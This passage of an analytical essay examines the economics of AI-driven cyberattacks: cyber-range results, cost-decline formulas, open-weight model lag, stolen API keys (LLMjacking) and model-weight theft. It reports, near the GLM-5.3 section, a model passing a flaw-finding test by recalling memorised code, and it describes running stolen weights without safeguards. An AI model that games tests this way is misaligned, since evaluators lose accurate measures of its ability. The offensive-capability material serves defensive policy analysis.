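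Some of the results fit Sanfilippo's argument closely. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled with plenty of tokens left. On AISI's other network, a simulated power plant, no model succeeded in April. A month later, the newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts.

If a model can finish the task at all, buying more attempts helps, as Breunig expected. Crosley calculates that a model with Kimi K3's success rate has a 65% chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts, assuming that the attempts are independent and the target doesn't change. But on a real network, a failed attempt might alert somebody. The Last Ones has no defenders or defensive software, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. Its designers also built in a route through the network and gave the model its initial access. AISI therefore could not say in April whether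 Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target.

### A harder network

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported the first successes on Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger security controls and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026), and its median run used 73.1 million tokens (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). That is fewer tokens than Opus 4.6 had available when it completed, on average, half the steps of an easier network.

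A jump from no successes to success on every try suggests that lack of ability had limited the models more than the number of tries. This isn't conclusive, because AISI thinks larger budgets could improve results, and GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded eventually.

Zero Energy also gives little evidence of how well a security team could stop such an attack. Zorz lists AISI's caveats. The computers ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI system responded to its alerts. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of Windows' own protections, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than intended. Unlike most organisations' networks, this one was small and used no cloud services.

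Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two generations on real software and hardware without planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 39% of hard ones, compared with 17%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

### When searching and repairing is enough

If Sanfilippo is right, a defender does not always have to outspend attackers. Suppose the owner of a program searches it for bugs with the best available model until no new ones turn up, and fixes them all. An attacker with the same model then has little left to find, whatever their budget. The owner has to search again when the code changes or a better model appears.

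Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out how long such a process takes. They have attacks on AI systems in mind, such as malicious prompts, but the mathematics also fits flaws in ordinary software. Suppose there are N flaws, and each round of testing has at least a probability ε of finding any flaw that remains. The owner repairs every flaw found and never undoes an earlier repair. Then

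**chance that any flaw remains after t rounds ≤ N(1 − ε)ᵗ**

With 100 flaws and a 5% chance of finding each one per round, 185 rounds are enough to be 99% sure that none remain. Twice as many flaws would take only 14 more rounds.

Sanfilippo objects that ε may be zero for the flaws that matter most, in which case the formula guarantees nothing. Majumdar and Chavan show that a growing program may also always have some flaw open, even if the owner eventually repairs every flaw.

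AISI tried this kind of search on its own research platform. Crosley reports that a model found a five-step route into a test copy using less than £150 of tokens, and that the whole project used less than £1,000 of tokens. But the project also needed the most experienced engineers to separate the important reports from the rest.

### Different rewards for the same search

Attackers and defenders may not have equal reasons to search, even with equal tools and prices. *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) describes A1, a system in which an AI model writes an exploit for a smart contract, tests it on a copy of the blockchain and uses the result to improve its next try. Gervais and Zhou ran A1 with six models on 36 contracts that attackers had already stolen from, allowing up to five tries per run. At least one model succeeded on 26 of the contracts.

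More tries helped the best model most. OpenAI's o3-pro succeeded in 14% of runs on the first try and in 54% by the fifth, while DeepSeek's R1 rose from 4% to 17%. Across all six models, the second try raised the success rate by an average of 9.7 percentage points, and the fifth by only 2.8.

Gervais and Zhou then imagined an attacker and a defender who both scan new contracts with A1. Each scan costs $3, one contract in a thousand has a flaw, and each side has an even chance of finding it first. The attacker takes the full value of the exploit, V. The defender reports the flaw and receives a reward, or bug bounty, of 10% of V. The expected profits per scan are

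**attacker: 0.001 × V/2 − $3**

**defender: 0.001 × 0.1V/2 − $3**

The attacker breaks even when an exploit is worth $6,000 and the defender when it is worth $60,000. This gap comes entirely from the defender's bounty being 10% of the exploit's value. The bounty also limits how many more scans the defender can fund. A $100,000 exploit pays for about 33,000 more scans by the attacker, while the $10,000 bounty pays for about 3,300 by the defender. Gervais and Zhou conclude that to restore the balance, bounties would have to approach the full value of the exploit or defenders' costs would have to fall by a factor of ten.

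The defender in this calculation is an outsider looking for rewards. The contract's owner could lose all of V, so the owner's break-even point is $6,000, the same as the attacker's. An owner who scans the contract before publishing it doesn't have to race anyone, so their break-even point is $3,000. These figures assume that a scan never misses a flaw. The assumed flaw rate is plausible, since the scan of 2,849 contracts described earlier found flaws in 0.07% of them. But the calculation ignores the cost of laundering the money, and an attacker who lost half the stolen money to laundering would need exploits worth $12,000.

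Gervais and Zhou estimated from 19 past thefts that A1 would have been more likely to produce an exploit before the real attacker struck if it had started searching earlier. With o3-pro, the chance was 46.5% if the search started as soon as the flaw appeared, 27% if it started a day later and 21% after a week.

### How much detection it takes to deter an attack

Defenders can also try to stop attacks that exploit flaws they have missed. Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026), in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics*, derive how reliable this has to be. Let c be the cost of an attack, b the gain if it succeeds, and d the probability that the defender detects and blocks it. The attacker can expect to gain b(1 − d) − c, which is negative when

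**d > 1 − c/b**

This is the profit condition from the first section, with 1 − d as the chance of success and no penalty. The table applies it to an attack that would bring in $10,000.

| Cost of the attack | Detection must exceed | Share of attacks that can get through |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 50% | Fewer than 1 in 2 |
| $1,000 | 90% | Fewer than 1 in 10 |
| $100 | 99% | Fewer than 1 in 100 |
| $10 | 99.9% | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 |

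When an attack becomes ten times cheaper, the defender has to cut the share of attacks it misses to a tenth to keep them unprofitable. A system that blocks 95% of attacks would deter someone who spends $1,000 per attempt but not someone who spends $100. It would still stop 95% of the cheaper attacks, but there might be many more of them.

Detection rates as high as 99.9% seem far off. Crosley reports that during AISI's exercise on its own platform, a basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the AI agent's activity, and a more advanced one flagged only some of it as unusual. The condition also assumes that a blocked attacker loses only the cost of the attempt. Any further penalty would lower the detection rate needed.

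### Faster repair and shared warnings

A defender who can't make attacks more expensive or detect nearly all of them may still be able to reduce b, what the attacker gains. In Majumdar and Chavan's second model, the defender first divides a budget between finding flaws before attackers do and repairing the damage sooner after a break-in. The attacker sees the result and decides how hard to search. Majumdar and Chavan calculate the cheapest combination that makes the attacker give up, but it isn't always worth buying. Depending on the costs, the defender may do best to fund both, only one or neither. In their numerical examples, faster repair could shorten break-ins without making them less likely.

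Cutting break-ins short is especially useful to defenders when attacks are cheap. Suppose an intruder gains $1,000 for each day inside a network, and the owner starts removing intruders after one day instead of ten. The gain falls from $10,000 to $1,000. If the attack costs $2,000, it no longer pays. If it costs $20, it still pays, but the intruder takes 90% less. The detection rate needed for deterrence also falls from 99.8% to 98%, so the defender can miss ten times as many attacks and still deter intruders. Faster removal does not help against a theft that takes seconds, such as emptying a smart contract.

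Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, gives a reason to doubt that defenders can simply outspend attackers. Attackers use AI to make their attacks stronger and also to get around the particular defences they meet, so each unit of defence becomes less effective. In Bono's model, the chance of a break-in is

**q = q₀h / [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δD)]**

where q₀ is the chance before either side uses AI, h is the strength that AI adds to the attack, D is the amount of defensive AI and δ is the effectiveness of each unit of it. Take q₀ = 20%, h = 1, δ = 1 and D = 4, which gives a 4.8% chance of a break-in. If the attacker's AI then doubles h and halves δ, the chance rises to 14.3%. To bring it back to 4.8%, the defender needs D = 18, or 4.5 times as much defensive AI as before. Defenders can use AI to attack their own systems and find the weak points first, but Bono expects this to narrow the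 gap without closing it, because they have to make each repair without interrupting the service or breaking something else.

Bono recommends sharing information about attacks. In the model, a defender with more systems to protect must spread a fixed budget more thinly, unless a warning from one system helps protect the others. If warnings carry over completely to the other systems, having more systems to attack gives the attacker no advantage. Bono also argues that companies spend too much on their own defences, which partly just send attackers to somebody else, and too little on shared warnings, which help everyone. Bono acknowledges that this argument goes beyond what the model proves.

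Bashir and colleagues also favour cooperation between neighbours. In their simulation, organisations copy the strategies of others that are doing better. When each deals only with its four nearest neighbours, defenders form clusters and attacks die out under a wider range of conditions than when all organisations interact with one another. But the attackers in this model are organisations that may switch to defence if it works better. A criminal group on another continent has no such neighbours to copy, so the result is weak evidence about how to stop one.

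Official advice after the Zero Energy result concentrated on cheaper measures than a spending race. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI had changed the risks for all organisations. It wants them to connect fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

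## How long a dangerous capability stays expensive

Bitcoin's difficulty adjustment makes its puzzles harder as computers improve. In Budish's equation Nc = R, if a new chip halves the cost c of a hash, the number of units N doubles. An attack that cost $5 million with the old chips therefore still costs $5 million with the new ones.

AI has no equivalent of Bitcoin's difficulty adjustment. A flaw in a program doesn't get harder to find as tokens get cheaper, so the cost of any particular attack keeps falling. Bitcoin's protection can shrink too, since its software halves the number of new coins per block about every four years. But AI prices halve in months, and a higher coin price can make up for Bitcoin's halving.

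### Where the savings come from

The computing cost of a task is the product of four numbers:

**cost = tokens needed × operations per token × cost per operation × seller's markup**

If each of them falls steadily, the rates add up. When the four numbers halve every h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄ months, the total cost halves every h months, where

**1/h = 1/h₁ + 1/h₂ + 1/h₃ + 1/h₄**

Better chips lower the cost per operation, but slowly. The amount of computation a dollar buys takes roughly two years or more to double.

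A model's operations per token depend mainly on how many weights it uses for each token. Developers can get good results from smaller models by training them on more text. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the ratio of training data to weights in use has grown 3.1-fold a year among open-weight models since 2022. Training computation is proportional to data times weights. If it stayed fixed, this growth would shrink models by a factor of 1.76 (the square root of 3.1) each year, and operations per token would halve about every 15 months. The true saving is smaller, because a model trained this way is somewhat weaker than the best one the same computation could have produced.

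Newer models also need fewer tokens. The number of tokens Claude models used per successful smart-contract exploit fell by 70.2% over about six months, equivalent to halving every 3.4 months. Combining this with the two slower rates gives a halving time of about 2.5 months, although the three figures come from different models and tasks.

Any company with suitable computers can sell access to an open-weight model, so competition keeps sellers from charging much more than the computation costs. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such host, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for programmers was handling at the end of March. The paper also describes a fear among investors that cheap open-weight models will destroy the leading companies' profit margins.

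Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed score was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test, or halving every 3.8 to 1.2 months. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) paired two open-weight models with earlier closed models that had performed about as well on short tasks, and compared costs on the tasks that both models in a pair always solved.

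| Closed model | Open-weight model | Months between releases | Cost per task, closed | Cost per task, open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | 4 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 | $12.50 | $0.28 |

The first pair implies that costs halved every three months, and the second that they halved in less than one month. The faster drop probably reflects DeepSeek's low prices more than technical progress, and a customer can make that saving only once. The gap is just as wide for longer attacks. A 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far into the network as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models for hacking. All these costs are based on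 the developers' advertised prices, and other hosts may charge more or less.

### The time until an attack pays

Suppose an attack costs C today and the cost halves every h months. Let V be the attacker's expected takings (the pV of the profit condition), and ignore penalties. After t months, the attack costs C × 2^(−t/h), which falls to V when

**t = h × log₂(C/V)**

A hypothetical attack that costs $80,000 and brings in $5,000 would break even once its cost fell 16-fold, or halved four times. If the cost halves every four months, that takes 16 months, and the attack is profitable after that. The table changes one assumption at a time.

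| Change | Months until the attack breaks even |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Cost halves every two months | 8 |
| Takings are $50,000 | 2.7 |
| Starting cost is $160,000 | 20 |
| Starting cost is $800,000 | 29.3 |
| Attacker also pays $3,000 that never falls | 21.3 |
| Attacker also pays $5,000 that never falls | Never |

Doubling the price of computation delays the attack by only one halving time, and a tenfold increase delays it by just over a year. An expense that doesn't fall with the price of computation, such as a money launderer's fee, can have a much larger effect. In this example, $5,000 of such expenses prevents the attack from ever becoming profitable, whereas $720,000 of extra computing costs only postpones it.

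In May 2025, finding a serious flaw in a little-used browser extension cost about 180 times what the flaw was worth, so the cost had to halve about 7.5 times to match the flaw's value. That would take nine months (until February 2026) at the fastest price decline Epoch AI measured, and 28 months (until September 2027) at the slowest. These estimates exclude the wages of whoever checks the model's reports, and those wages may not fall.

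The formula also assumes that the attacker can already buy the capability. If no available model can carry out the attack, the cost drops suddenly when a capable one appears and declines gradually after that.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Anyone who downloads published weights can run them without the developer's safeguards. A company that controls who uses its model can therefore restrict a new capability for roughly as long as open-weight models take to match the best closed ones.

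AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed the closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. In May, America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2026) put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind in general ability. Edwards and Emberson (2026) used Epoch AI's combined score from many tests and found that open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) used the same kind of scoring for hacking and found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind.

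| Measured by | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4-Pro | General | 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May | The best at each date | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, long attacks | Just under 7 months |
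| Lee and Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Lee and Barry counted back from October, whereas AISI counted back from the open-weight model's release, so the October figure does not mean that the gap had widened since July. GLM-5.3 came out in August with a score between those of closed models from March and April, so by AISI's method it was four or five months behind.

Lyptus Research measured the gap by the length of task a model can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, this length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open-weight models were also 5.7 months behind. That lag is one doubling time, so open-weight models could complete tasks about half as long.

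These comparisons may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones that developers cannot prepare for, and found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On that basis, a measured lag of six months could be nearly a year. According to the post, though, private tests might exaggerate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosts, some of which may run them badly.

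### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

AISI warned in July that the lag it had measured did not show whether open-weight models would reproduce Mythos Preview's large April jump, but two Chinese models soon provided evidence on this.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. A week after the release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it above GLM-5.2 but well below the best closed models. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench, a test with 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. All of Kimi K3's score came from partial progress, because it never reached the final stage, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. The best closed models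 reached that stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

Z.ai announced its GLM-5.3 model on 14 August. It considered the model so good at hacking that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's own results. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5, a later version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic also restricts. In a timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. If each further tripling of the time added another 25 tasks, GLM-5.3 would need about 54 hours to match what Mythos 5 did in two.

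In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits on its own. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but others also found a large advance. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's.

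GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once in tests by the firm Irregular, the best result the firm had recorded for an open-weight model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a weakness in another of Irregular's tests, in which the model had to find flaws that the testers had added to well-known open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs examined, the model relied on its memory of the code. A model that has memorised the original can spot a change without working out why it is dangerous, so such tests overstate its ability to find undiscovered flaws. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models.

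Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list the scores behind Lee and Barry's comparison. GLM-5.3 scored 160, GPT-5.5 scored 162 and Mythos Preview scored 165, although some models' scores rest on only a few tests. By these scores, the open-weight GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview within five months.

The arrival of capable open-weight models matters more for access than for price. In June, turning a Windows security update into an exploit cost about $2,000 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and no other model tested could do it. In October, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits from security fixes for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The targets differ, so these figures don't show that the price halved, but attackers no longer needed Anthropic's permission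 to get this kind of work done.

Running GLM-5.3 still takes powerful hardware. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model has 320 billion weights, which at one byte each would fill the memory of about ten top gaming graphics cards. But an attacker can rent a suitable server by the hour, and may soon be able to use a consumer graphics card instead. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for such cards matched the performance of the best models within a year.

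### Rules based on training compute

Some laws use how much computation went into training a model to decide which developers need extra oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and requires its developer to assess and reduce the risks. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets the threshold at 10²⁶.

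A common estimate of the operations needed is

**training operations = 6 × weights in use per token × training tokens**

A hypothetical model that uses 40 billion weights per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is below the European threshold. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token would take 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations on the same number of tokens, which is above the European threshold but below the Californian one. If a rented chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, reaching the European threshold costs about $14 million and reaching the Californian threshold about $140 million.

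A training-compute threshold is easy to apply because developers know roughly how much computation they will use before training starts, well before anyone can test the finished model. It does not affect small companies or most university researchers. It can also cover models that are cheap to run, since a small model trained on a very large amount of text may exceed it.

But the threshold stays fixed while the computation needed for a given capability falls. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated from a decade of language models that this requirement had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that first required 10²⁶ operations would require 10²⁵ after about 27 months. To keep covering models with that capability, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold eightfold every two years, which would also cover more and more developers whose models pose little danger. If they leave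 it unchanged, many ordinary models will exceed it as budgets grow, while some dangerous ones stay below it.

noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 "uses the same base model as GLM-5.2" and that all the improvement came from post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text. A rule based only on the original training run could not distinguish the two models, although GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing attack code. Both laws also count later training, but they add it to the total, so even a modest amount of post-training aimed at a dangerous skill may barely change the figure.

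Users can also make up for less training by spending more on inference. In Lyptus Research's tests, GPT-5.3 Codex could complete tasks of up to 3.1 hours with a budget of 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. At the pace Lyptus measured, an equal gain from better models would have taken ten months. Training thresholds don't measure this gain. But users must pay for the extra tokens on every attempt, so the cost of using a model replaces the cost of training one as the obstacle.

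Training compute is therefore more useful for deciding which models to test than for judging which are dangerous. The British and American institutes published their measurements of Kimi K3's hacking ability within a week of its release, and even that was soon enough only because Moonshot had not yet published the weights.

### What a delay is worth

Falling prices make some capabilities cheap later than others. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability when it appeared. By the time GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had reached 171 points on the same scale. An attacker who needs the best model still has to get access to one that its developer controls, and each generation brings new models of this kind.

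Defenders can use the months before a dangerous capability becomes widely available. According to Fasano and colleagues, the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before comparable models became widely available. The figure comes from the company that chose to restrict the model, and a vulnerability remains dangerous until the software's owners fix it and users install the fix. Even Z.ai's two weeks would sometimes be long enough for this, since Microsoft's update service for organisations forces a restart on day 11.

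The formula for the time to profit can include these repairs. Suppose they halve the attacker's expected takings every g months while the cost of the attack halves every h months. The attack then breaks even after

**t = log₂(C/V) / (1/h − 1/g)**

In the invented example, an attack that cost $80,000 and brought in $5,000 would become profitable after 16 months. If takings halve every 12 months, the wait grows to 24 months. If they halve every four months, as fast as the cost, the attack never becomes profitable. Defenders can therefore keep an attack unprofitable while prices fall, provided they reduce what an attacker gains at the same pace. That is more plausible for a fixed set of old programs than for an organisation that adds new software every week.

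The available time is short by the standards of most organisations. GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that broke into AISI's harder network, was in use by late October 2026. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind, anyone will be able to download a comparable model by late May 2027.

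## Stolen accounts, stolen weights and copied models

An attacker who doesn't want to wait for an open-weight equivalent may still be able to get a frontier model for less than its listed price. The simplest way is to use an account that somebody else pays for.

### Somebody else's bill

Programs access AI models over the internet with a key, a long password that identifies the account to charge. Anyone who obtains a company's key can run models at the company's expense. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, after cryptojacking, in which criminals mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers.

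*The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) is based on break-ins that Google's security firm, Mandiant, investigated during the year. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes its main figures: fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases, and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the thieves' access. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) adds a case with more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or at least 17 a second. Several victims had never switched on the AI services they were paying for.

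When AISI gave Claude models 100 million tokens to attack its simulated company network, each attempt cost about $85. One day of charges at $100,000 would pay for nearly 1,200 such attempts.

Many thieves sell the access instead of using it. According to Muncaster, some groups now specialise in breaking in and others in reselling access through gateways that pool stolen keys and forward customers' requests. One of these services offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, and one victim company received almost $1 million of the resulting bills.

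The table compares the listed price with that subscription for a hypothetical attacker who makes 100 attempts a month, each costing $85 at the listed price, and succeeds in one of every 50.

| | Listed price | Resold access |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per month | $8,500 | $60 |
| Cost per attempt | $85 | $0.60 |
| Expected cost per success | $4,250 | $30 |
| Expected cost per success if the listed price doubles | $8,500 | $30 |

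The subscriber can profit from victims worth $31 each. Doubling the listed price hurts honest customers and doubles the bill of the stolen account's owner, but the subscriber still pays $60. Over time, a higher listed price might even encourage theft, because resellers could charge more and still undercut it.

Google's figures do not show how much the resellers earn. If each subscriber used $1,000 worth of tokens a month, a victim's $1 million loss would correspond to 1,000 monthly subscriptions, or $60,000 in sales. The reseller would collect only six cents per dollar the victim lost, but would still profit if the keys cost less than $60,000 to obtain.

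A spending limit restricts a stolen account much as the email puzzles restricted a hijacked PC. If every account had a limit of $1,000 a day, a reseller would need 100 stolen accounts to supply what one unlimited account has supplied in a day. Google's recommended measures include spending limits and stronger login checks. Spending limits barely affect honest customers with predictable needs.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to frontier models at a discount and ignore the developers' regional restrictions. Some of the demand comes from researchers and students who live in restricted regions or can't afford the official price. As the title suggests, customers may not get the model they paid for. An attacker who unknowingly gets a weaker model is less likely to succeed and may have no chance at all.

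### Cheap attacks in autumn 2026

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported in November 2026 that attackers had been using automated hacking frameworks since September. These programs let an AI model run an attack, and their makers had intended them for people testing their own defences. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that the agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to the frameworks, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

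The NCSC did not say how many attackers used each, but the costs are close enough that many could use either. A hundred 100-million-token attempts with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost $119, about twice the $60 subscription. A subscriber therefore saves little money, but may get a much better model without needing an account in their own name.

The agency also found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that their tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. The tools changed the speed, persistence and cost of the attacks. The profit condition predicts this when only C falls. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned that attackers could now find and exploit, on a large scale, weaknesses that organisations used to tolerate.

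The frameworks are easy to detect for now, although future ones may not be. The agency believes established good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen.

### What the weights are worth to a thief

A developer can shut down a stolen account but can't take back stolen weights. The thief can run the model on other computers, without safeguards or monitoring, for as long as it remains useful.

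*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, explains that weights are an attractive target because they are the product of everything a developer spends on data, research and computation. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost an estimated $5 or less per million tokens. At that rate, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. A thief also needs to know the model's architecture, which describes how the weights fit together, but this is much less information, more people know it, and it may be possible to infer it from the weights.

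An attempt to steal weights pays when

**p(T + S − H) > K + F**

Here p is the chance of success, T is the training cost the thief avoids, and S is the commercial or strategic value of having the model now. H is the cost of hardware to run it, which the thief pays only if the theft succeeds. K is the cost of the attempt, and F is the expected penalty.

A thief saves the training cost, T, only if it would otherwise have trained an equally good model. A criminal gang that steals a model trained for $200 million gains only S, the money it can make with the model, because it could never have spent that much on training. A large competitor or a government may gain both T and S.

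In a hypothetical case, a rich competitor considers stealing one of two models, which cost $100 million and $1 billion to train. Everything else is the same, and the competitor faces no penalty.

| | $100 million model | $1 billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Training cost avoided (T) | $100 million | $1,000 million |
| Value of having the model now (S) | $50 million | $50 million |
| Hardware to run it (H) | $20 million | $20 million |
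| Gain if the theft succeeds | $130 million | $1,030 million |
| Expected gain at a 20% chance of success | $26 million | $206 million |
| Cost of the attempt (K) | $30 million | $30 million |
| Expected profit | −$4 million | $176 million |

The higher training cost keeps out imitators who can raise $100 million but not $1 billion. It also makes the theft worth attempting, because the thief avoids ten times as much expense for the same $30 million. The developer of the cheaper model can deter this competitor by keeping the chance of success below 23%. The developer of the more expensive one has to keep it below 2.9%, or make the attempt cost more than $206 million. Developers therefore need better security as the compute cost of training rises, and spending more on training does not provide it.

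A stolen model loses value as other developers catch up. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated, reproducing the $1 billion model costs $500 million after eight months and $125 million after two years, which is about when the theft stops being profitable. In practice the time may be much shorter, because T falls to zero once a free model is as good as the stolen one, and open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by months rather than years.

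A thief who has to break in again for every model may therefore get little use out of each. But RAND reports that most intrusions by the most capable groups go undiscovered for years. An intruder who stays inside can take each new model as it appears, and spread the effort of breaking in over all of them.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from governments, AI companies and the security industry, and identified 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights, in nine categories. They include exploiting software flaws, bribing employees and, at the extreme, a military takeover. Attackers have already used most of them against organisations, though not necessarily to steal AI models.

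The report sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and skills, and defines a security level for each. A developer at a given level should be able to resist the corresponding class and every weaker one. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes level 1 as stopping amateurs, level 3 as stopping criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 as being for a developer that a state has made a priority target. Eight of the 38 methods are probably beyond the three weakest classes but within reach of one or both of the strongest two.

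The experts rated how likely a single operation using each method would be to succeed against an average technology company. Repeated operations are more dangerous, since 20 independent operations with a 5% chance each would have a 64% chance of at least one success. The experts agreed fairly well about weaker attackers and much less about states. They considered insiders a serious danger at every level.

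RAND also warns against judging a system's security by the price of a single attack. For example, an exploit for the Chrome browser might cost an estimated $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state agency that already has one can reuse it on many targets, so each additional operation costs far less.

Such agencies can also afford failed attempts. The US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, and North Korea reportedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year. The hypothetical $30 million attempt would use 4% to 7.5% of that. A government may care more about what a rival could do with the model than about any amount of money, in which case S has no obvious upper limit.

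RAND's later report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends its earlier work on weights to the techniques behind a model. It lists 44 ways of stealing these techniques and proposes another five security levels. Techniques are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and a short conversation may be enough to reveal one. They are also worth less to a thief than finished weights because the thief still has to pay for training, although a good technique may reduce that cost.

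Another RAND report examines how governments could enforce security standards, drawing on the rules for nuclear, chemical and health care organisations. It concludes that such rules need a capable institution to run them, clear requirements, and ways to check compliance and enforce them. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach the highest security level. Developers do not seem to have reached it yet. According to the FAR.AI talk, some weights were still on researchers' own computers, although the speaker expected more of them to be kept in data centres.

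### Two incidents in October 2026

Two incidents in October 2026 tested the security of leading developers, without any reported loss of weights. TechSpot reported in *OpenAI employee arrested...* (2026) that an OpenAI engineer had been arrested, accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights, and Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. A microphone can't record model weights, but it might pick up the kind of know-how RAND's later report covers. The accusation also fits the experts' concern about insiders.

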